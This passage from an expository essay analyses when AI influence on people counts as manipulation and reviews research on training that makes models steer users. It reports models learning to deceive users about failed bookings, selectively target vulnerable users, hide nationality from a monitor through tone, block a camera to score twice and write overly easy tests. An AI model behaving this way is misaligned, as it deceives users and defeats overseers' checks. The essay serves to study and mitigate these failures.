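- the influence is hidden, especially if it serves an objective that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect;
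- it exploits emotional, social or cognitive weaknesses;
- it is tailored to the individual, whether once, within a session or over a longer period.

Steering can be manipulative without all of these being present. The judgment depends on whether the influence benefits the user or serves a competing interest. The influence is worse if the user is especially vulnerable, the resulting action is hard to reverse, or the influencer has much more power than the user.

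Harm therefore matters when judging how wrong manipulation is, not when deciding whether something is manipulation. An assistant that secretly encourages a lonely person to see more of their friends may be manipulating them, but it has a better excuse than one that secretly encourages them to depend on the assistant. Shen and colleagues also point out that what is good for society can differ from what is good for the individual. An assistant that talked someone out of a carefully considered choice for everyone else's benefit would be prosocial but still paternalistic.

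Personalisation is the weakest of the three signs of manipulation, because a good coach also adapts each drill to the player. Personalisation seems to matter mainly because it can make the other two worse, by finding an individual's weaknesses or making the influence harder for others to notice.

Philosophers also disagree about when manipulation is wrong. Suppose an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Few philosophers would call this wrong all things considered. Some hold that manipulation always counts against an action but can be outweighed by other considerations, so the interrogator should still prefer an honest method if one would work. Others see nothing wrong with manipulation in a case like this. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because it includes many small influences that make social life easier,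 such as putting an insecure person at ease.

### Five cases

The criteria give these results for five kinds of steering:

| Case | Does the steering agent intend the change? | Is the influence covert? | Does it exploit a fault in how the target decides? | Is the target worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coach sets drills to change how a player plays | Yes | No, the player knows what drills are for | No | Usually not |
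| A mediator openly announces a payment for hunting stag | Yes | No | No | No |
| A partner cooperates to win trust, then defects | Yes | Yes, the partner hides the plan to defect | Yes, it relies on a false expectation | Yes, compared with honest cooperation |
| A program extorts a naive learner | Yes, by the fixed-response test | The question may not apply | Only in part | Depends on the comparison |
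| A recommender shifts a user's tastes | Hard to tell from outside | Usually | Depends on how it does so | People disagree |

The steering agent intends the change in at least four of the five cases, so intent does little to distinguish them. The coach and the open payment pass every other test. The philosopher Joseph Raz describes manipulation as perverting the way a person decides while leaving their options unchanged. On this account, the payment passes because the mediator makes hunting stag a better option and leaves the hunters to respond as they normally would. A payment could still be objectionable for other reasons, for example if the mediator used it to get desperate people to take a serious risk.

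Betraying trust is manipulative on every account. In the two-episode game, the target's payoff is 2 lower than under honest cooperation. A target that only copies the last move has no expectations to betray, but a person in its place would have taken the first move as a sign of the next one.

Of the two tactics M-FOS used on its naive learner, extortion is a form of pressure that resembles a hard bargain, since the learner is right to cooperate more. The other tactic, suddenly switching to defection, comes closer to exploiting a weakness because it works only on a learner that adapts slowly.

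Whether the recommender is manipulative depends on facts missing from the description. It might introduce someone to jazz, which they then enjoy for its own sake, or it might keep them angry because angry users click more. Both shift the user's tastes in ways that raise the recommender's reward.

### Can a program be manipulated?

Anyone can manipulate a program in the sense that a pilot manipulates a plane's controls, but the moral sense of the word is harder to apply. Cohen argues that calling an influence manipulative means seeing it as operating a person as if they were a mechanism. A naive learner already is a mechanism, so treating it as one doesn't wrong it.

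The account of manipulation as covert influence has a similar difficulty. A learner that updates five probabilities isn't aware of any influence, so either everything that affects it is covert or the word "covert" doesn't apply. The learner also has no considered preferences for an influence to override, and no judgement apart from the rule it follows, so it can't be tempted to act against its better judgement.

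The idea of exploiting a weakness carries over better. Swap regret even measures how much reward a learner can lose through a weakness, as with the mean-based learner of Deng and colleagues. In that game, the steering agent made the learner respond badly to the learner's own rewards, which is close to some philosophers' view that manipulation stops people from responding to their reasons.

Even so, it isn't clear that the loss matters to the learner. Its reward is a number that a designer chose, and changing its sign would turn every loss into a gain. For a program on its own, "exploitation" is therefore a safer word than "manipulation". The loss matters much more clearly when the program acts for someone. If a seller learns to exploit an advertiser's bidding agent, the advertiser pays more than necessary and may never find out why. The seller has then covertly influenced the advertiser's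 spending at the advertiser's expense, and the four dimensions apply to the advertiser without difficulty.

Language models are a less clear case. They can respond to false statements much as a misled person would, and they can answer questions about what they expect and whether they approve of a change. It is unclear whether these answers express beliefs and preferences in the sense that the accounts require, and steering a model successfully doesn't show whether they do.

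### Does manipulation have a precise definition?

To train a system not to manipulate people, a designer needs a way to recognise manipulation. One objection to using covertness as the test is that it isn't a property of a message. A headline that one reader sees through may play on another reader's fears, so whether it is covert seems to depend on the reader or on social convention. If so, a system couldn't optimise for or against covertness.

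The reply is that a system can use covert methods without aiming to be covert. If a recommender earns more clicks by appealing to emotions that users don't notice, it may learn to do so unless its training discourages it. This explains how hidden influence can arise but doesn't give the designer a way to penalise it, so it only partly answers the objection.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay about giving a future AI a motive not to manipulate people, makes a broader sceptical argument. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we feel that the press really came from Bob's will and not from Ahmed's. The essay argues that this feeling depends on treating a person's will as uncaused, when all desires have causes, including biology and surroundings. The better a machine could predict someone, the less it would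 need the idea that some of their decisions are truly their own. The essay adds that part of the difference between "counsel" and "manipulation" is whether we approve.

The essay goes on to examine several ways to replace the intuition with something more exact:

- **Compare people with how they would be if the AI did nothing.** This would penalise the AI for telling them plain facts, since facts also change what people want.
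- **Compare them with what they would conclude after unlimited reflection.** The essay finds this worth considering, but its author knows of no way to train an AI to pursue something so abstract.
- **Make the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting.** An AI that explains a difficult idea has to care whether people understand it, and what they come to believe affects what they want.
- **Limit the AI's impact.** Good advice can change someone's life as much as manipulation can.
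- **Have the AI learn which interactions people consider good.** Over time, the AI could shift people's standards along with everything else.

Steering poses a particular problem when each interaction moves someone's standards slightly. They may approve of every step by the standards they hold at the time, but they might have rejected the final result if someone had described it to them at the start.

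One answer to the argument about causes is that Ahmed's belief about the button is false, whether or not his will has causes. Accounts based on reasoning need only distinguish influences that help people respond to their reasons from those that get in the way. This works well for beliefs, which can be checked against the facts. It works less well for basic desires, where there may be no fact to check, and the essay is mainly about desires.

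Another answer is to accept that there is no exact definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Cohen similarly thinks cases can only resemble clear examples more or less closely. Barnhill suggests it is often more useful to identify the particular feature that bothers people and ask whether that feature is a problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

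An approximate definition of manipulation is more useful to a court than to someone training an AI. A court can consider unusual cases as they arise, but an AI that optimises hard against the definition will tend to find the cases that the definition gets wrong. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* raises a related concern, that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but can backfire in some cases.

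### Would the influence survive disclosure?

Partial tests can still be useful. For example, Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". This suggests telling the target what the steering agent is doing and why, and seeing whether the influence still works.

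The coach's drills would still work if they were disclosed. So would the promise to the stag hunters, even if the mediator had kept it secret at first, because hunting stag is better for them whatever their partner does. The same reasoning applies to payment schemes whose rules the players don't see in advance, since the influence is hidden but would work without being hidden. The mediator that uses payments to discover the players' payoffs is a more doubtful case, because a player who understood the scheme might behave differently to attract larger payments later.

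A plan to win someone's trust and then betray it would fail if the target knew about it. Extortion would still work, because a target that knows the policy is fixed does best by cooperating. Like the covert account, the test therefore detects trickery but not pressure.

Lu and colleagues came close to running this test on a program. They let a target see M-FOS's next policy and learn a reply before playing, but didn't show it the plan for the whole series. M-FOS kept about 87% of its gain over mutual defection.

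With people, much less of the influence remained after disclosure. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. After the third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. For these participants, the interface then labelled manipulative replies, and they could open a label to see the tactic, its possible effect on them and the hidden incentive it might serve. Participants who received these disclosures moved 3.3 points towards the hidden objective on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who did not.

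This suggests that most of the influence depended on people not knowing about it, but the experiment can't quite establish that. The model had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, so people who saw the warnings may also have faced weaker persuasion. The experiment also didn't test similar warnings on an honest adviser. People may distrust any advice that comes with a warning, in which case good advice would fail the test too. Another experiment could disclose an honest adviser's aims and methods in the same format and compare how much influence each adviser lost.

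Disclosure also requires someone to know what to disclose. Smith and colleagues took their labels from the model's record of which tactic it had planned to use. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies without that record, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task scored at most 0.11 against their labels. Outside an experiment, the steering agent may be the only party able to disclose its tactics accurately, and it may have a reason not to.

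Another partial test is to ask people about the change itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. People give the first answer before they are steered, but they may not know enough then to foresee what they would come to value. The second answer is better informed, though the steering may have produced it.

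## Steering that training produces unasked, and ways to remove the incentive

In most of the earlier examples, someone such as a coach, a mediator or a researcher who wrote a hidden objective into a prompt wanted the target to change. But a system that learns from people's reactions can start changing people without anyone asking it to. Three conditions make this likely. The first is that the reward comes from people's reactions, which depend on their preferences, beliefs or moods. The second is that the system's actions affect those preferences, beliefs or moods. The third is that training credits an action with later rewards as well as the immediate one.

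A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a simple example. A website suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves if they don't click on one. The user clicks on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on), while five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2.

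A learning program that tries both sequences and keeps the more successful one will show pandas. It needs no information about users except their clicks. The first panda post is an instrumental action, since a cat post would have been more likely to get a click. A program that counted only the next click would show cats.

Crediting an action with later rewards strengthens the incentive to steer, but the incentive can exist without it. Writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people usually read a post before deciding whether to like it, so the post can change their mood in time to affect that decision.

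### Early evidence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied such incentives in a simulated recommender. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) later reused the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. In it, neural networks predict which topics each type of user will click on. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, an outer procedure replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best.

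A network scores well if its users have become easy to predict, so the outer procedure favours networks that make users more predictable. Over time, the simulated users' tastes became more predictable. This can happen even if each network's own learning optimises only for the next click, because the selection between networks depends on results over a longer period. A company that tests several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best monthly engagement selects in much the same way.

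According to Ward, Everitt and colleagues, Carroll and three co-authors showed in 2022, in a toy environment, that one can use a record of a user's interactions with a recommender to learn how its recommendations change the user's preferences.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved from recommenders to language models. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. There were four settings:

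- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The model's booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences.
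- **Politics.** Users hinted at their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The advice setting is the clearest case of steering, because the model gained by changing what users did, which changed how they later rated it. In the therapy and politics settings, it could earn a good rating by telling users what they already wanted to hear. But Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, because they designed the simulated users to enjoy the harmful action.

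In another version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when these were 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It could single out such a small group because treating them differently did not reduce its reward from the other 98%.

Behaviour like this is hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. With the same share of susceptible users, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and toxic language.

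Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But no real users took part, and most of the rewarded conversations lasted one or two turns. Training over ten turns was unstable and didn't clearly increase harmful behaviour, so the experiments provide little evidence about influence that builds up over weeks. Paid raters should be harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

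### Later evidence

A model can also learn to steer another model that makes decisions about people. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant each loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did 70% of the time. A separate model monitored the rewritten text and penalised any mention of nationality.

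After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model incurred almost no penalties, but its decisions were more accurate than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In its summaries, it described a Welsh teacher's low disposable income as a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that an otherwise identical English teacher's finances needed careful consideration. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the trained model's accuracy fell sharply.

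In another experiment, a frozen model made the final decision, and the rewriting model learned to influence it through tone in the same way, though nobody had instructed it to. However, the monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality only indirectly. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

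Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which reports that sycophantic AI makes people more dependent on it and less inclined to act for others' benefit. If dependent people use an assistant more or rate it more highly, training on usage or ratings would reward the assistant for making them dependent.

### Why serving people's preferences is not enough

Training a system to give people what they want is an obvious remedy, but if the system can change their preferences, someone has to decide which ones count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a hypothetical person named Bob. At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would value the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100.

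If we count doing nothing as worth 0, three exposures have these values:

| Preferences that count | Value of three exposures | Best policy for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show conspiracy theories |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | Show conspiracy theories |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | Do nothing |

The first row resembles a recommender rewarded for each click as it happens. The second resembles training a language model on ratings people give after reading an answer. Judged by Bob's final preferences, even a single exposure is worthwhile, because the exposure itself makes him approve of it.

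Using Bob's initial preferences also has problems, though it seems safer. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when he first met the AI, it will keep him one and draw him back in if he loses interest. Fixed preferences can also require the AI to change someone. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the AI motivates him to become one. He hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

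Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Besides the three in the table, an AI could serve the preferences people would have had without it, or serve their current preferences without changing how those preferences would naturally develop. It could consider only one step at a time, or serve a single set of preferences its designers consider correct. The eighth objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This objective protects Bob, but the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

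All eight either permit unwanted influence or can be too restrictive to be useful. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone which influence is unwanted. The values in Bob's example could equally describe a student who hates lessons at first and later appreciates them, and many people would then favour the student's later preferences. The paper still expresses cautious optimism, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

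### Path-specific objectives

Another approach is to remove the system's incentive to change preferences, so that designers don't have to decide which preferences are best. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a *path-specific objective*, which rewards an agent only for effects that don't pass through a chosen part of the world. The method has three steps.

First, the designers name the part that the agent shouldn't use as a means. The paper calls such a part *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to harm it through deliberate influence. In a recommender, the delicate part could be the user's interests. The designers could leave out the user's loyalty to the site, since earning loyalty through good service seems acceptable.

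Second, they model how the delicate part would have developed without the agent's influence. They can simulate the user under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations, or use a rule for how interests usually change. The simplest option is to assume the user's interests stay as they are now.

Third, they score each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part had developed this way. Let Z_a be the user's interests after action a, and Z_ā their interests after a default action ā. An ordinary agent chooses a to maximise the expected value of U(a, Z_a), where U is total reward. An agent with a path-specific objective maximises the expected value of U(a, Z_ā) instead. Because Z_ā doesn't depend on a, the agent can't raise its score by changing the user's interests, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

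On the website, the agent now assumes that a user's interest in pandas will stay at 40% for every post. It expects five panda posts to get 0.66 clicks, compared with 0.97 for cat posts, so it shows cats and gets about half the clicks it could have had. The agent doesn't try to keep the user's interests the same. If a film later makes the user love pandas, the agent can respond by showing panda posts.

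Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used the simulated recommender described earlier to test all three ways of modelling the user's interests. Each slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. An earlier remedy, which moved recommenders between groups of users so that each recommender benefited less from its own influence, slowed the drift at first. But it also improved accuracy, which led to more drift later.

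Some drift remained with every method. Even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. A path-specific objective makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. The agent will still show content that, like the persuasive videos discussed earlier, fits a user's present views but may also radicalise them. Derek's AI would still encourage him to become a poet, since that was his ambition before it influenced him.

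The second step is also difficult. Beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure the required effect directly, because nobody can observe a user who has seen the posts but has the interests of someone who hasn't. Designers can calculate this effect in a simulation, but they need a realistic model of how people change. Real recommenders mostly have click data, which doesn't cleanly separate original interests from influenced ones. The reader who proposed the panda example suggests that using only one post per user would avoid this problem but discard most of the training data.

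### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Armstrong and Gorman argue that a path-specific objective can fail even when its designers have correctly identified what to protect. Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to arrange such matches, the designers have the AI predict what the player would buy if their opinion of the weapons hadn't changed.

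This works if the choice is between a plain sword and an equally good but flashier, more expensive one. The AI predicts that a player with their original opinion would buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent they met, so it gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace starts to overrate maces, but also starts to learn how to use one. The AI must predict what players would buy if they had learned about maces but kept their original opinion of them, and its data contain no such players. Opinion and skill explain the purchases in the data equally well. If the AI attributes the purchases to skill, it predicts that players would buy the mace even if their opinion hadn't changed, so it still matches them with opponents who use maces.

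A few unusual players might have the missing combination, but they could make matters worse. For example, an artist might learn about maces without changing their opinion of them, and buy one because it looks good. The AI would then base its treatment of all players on the artist.

A researcher who co-wrote the criticised proposal agreed that the agent could still influence the player's opinion as a side effect, and said the absence of a control incentive shows only that changing the opinion isn't one of the agent's goals. A critic replied that the problem is more serious, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were trying to change opinions. The researcher accepted that there might be subtleties here.

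The objective may be correct while the AI's model of the player is wrong, but the player is worse off either way. Better data would help in this example. If some players learned to use a mace in a practice mode, without first losing to one, the designers could measure the effect of skill separately. It would be much harder to separate everything a person learns by seeing a post from everything the post makes them want.

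### Shorter horizons and foresighted approval

A simpler remedy is to stop rewarding an agent for what happens later. The website would then show cats. An AI that looked only one or two steps ahead, and judged each step by Bob's preferences at the time, would gain nothing by exposing him to conspiracy theories.

A short horizon removes influence that takes time to be rewarded, but it can worsen influence that is rewarded immediately and does harm later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that optimises only one step ahead will always show clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may not. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

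A short horizon also makes an agent less useful, because many good plans take several steps. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is meant to recover some of this usefulness. For each action, the agent receives the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training never credits an action with rewards that arrive later. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

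In the loan experiment, the rewriting step now learned only from the score for the rewrite, so it was not rewarded for helping the later decision. The model reached about the best accuracy possible without nationality, and its performance hardly changed when the researchers changed the nationality. Ordinary training had produced a more accurate model because that model used nationality.

In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its programs passed these but did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. Training with MONA lowered the model's score on its own tests but improved its programs, which did better on the researchers' tests.

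The clearest figures come from a small grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees this happen, but an agent that blocks the camera with another box can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the first two rows of this table from data that the original researchers had released, and added a small pilot experiment of his own:

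| Training | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Exact approval requires the overseer to know how valuable each move is to an agent that plays as intended, which is rarely the case in practice. Heath replaced this knowledge with a model that learned from examples. His best version never blocked the camera, but it usually failed to complete the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to discover the trick. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

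MONA also prevents an agent from learning good plans that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a mistake. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because the risks it addresses were still limited.

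MONA doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate the overseer within a single step. In the therapy setting of Williams and colleagues, one encouraging reply was enough to get a thumbs-up, so MONA wouldn't help if that rating were used as the overseer's approval.

It also fails if approval depends on what happens after the action. The loan model steered the frozen decision-maker in an experiment where approval came from letting the frozen model finish the task and checking the result. The overseer must therefore judge an action by whether it seems useful in advance, and can't revise that judgement after seeing how that action turned out.

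### Penalties on preference change

Designers can also estimate what users' preferences would have been without the system, and subtract a penalty from its reward if their actual preferences differ. Suppose the penalty is c clicks for each user who becomes fond of pandas. Since 40% of users do, the panda sequence is worth 2 − 0.4c. The website switches to cats only if c is more than about 2.6. With a smaller penalty, the panda sequence still gives more reward, so the website continues to change its users' preferences.

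The right penalty depends on how much the system gains from influence, which designers may not know. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that a large penalty also creates an incentive to keep preferences close to the baseline, so the system may try to stop users from developing new interests. A website might avoid showing anything unfamiliar, even to someone who would have enjoyed it. With a path-specific objective, the system gains nothing from either changing or preserving users' interests.

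The strictest rule forbids a system from making preferences develop differently than they would have without it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues found that in most of their examples, the only policy this rule allowed was to do nothing. It would also prevent a tutor or a therapy assistant from doing its job.

### A second AI that helps the evaluator

People might give better feedback if a second AI pointed out errors and attempts at manipulation. This makes some kinds of influence harder, but Ward, Everitt and colleagues show that it doesn't remove the incentive to influence the person. The first AI's behaviour still affects the person who provides its reward. It also gains an incentive to deceive the second AI, and the two might even cooperate to manipulate the person if both would benefit.

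A helper that examines the system's internal workings has the same weakness if its findings affect the reward, because training can then favour systems that are harder to interpret. Reading a model's written reasoning may not help much either. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

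The experiments described earlier show how a helper can fail. In the loan task, the monitor's average penalty was less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model used nationality throughout. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. The filter removed the influence that was easiest to recognise, but training still rewarded the model for influencing users.

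Mixing in examples from ordinary safety training did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

### Warnings to users

Warnings can make a system's influence less effective without changing its incentives. In the experiment described earlier, Smith and colleagues' warning interface, DISARM, reduced movement towards a harmful hidden objective by 78%.

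People who saw the warnings had less trust in the assistant's good intentions (an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.0 without warnings) and rated its advice as more biased (5.6 compared with 4.3). The warnings had less effect on whether people planned to follow the advice. The warnings also didn't reduce people's confidence in their own beliefs, which rose by about 11 points in both groups.

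Many people noticed the warnings but didn't push back. They just continued the conversation in 40.5% of their messages and questioned the assistant's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who pushed back less tended to move further towards the hidden objective, though this may be because people who were already hard to persuade argued more. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like this could make people feel safe to keep talking to a manipulative assistant when they would do better to leave.

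After learning what the assistant had been doing, people in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell more among those who had seen the warnings.

DISARM's task so far has been easier than detecting influence that a model learned in training, because DISARM's labels came from the assistant's own record of its tactics. A model that learns from people's ratings to influence them may keep no such record. If developers kept training the model on the reactions of warned users, it would also earn the most reward from influence that the warnings missed.
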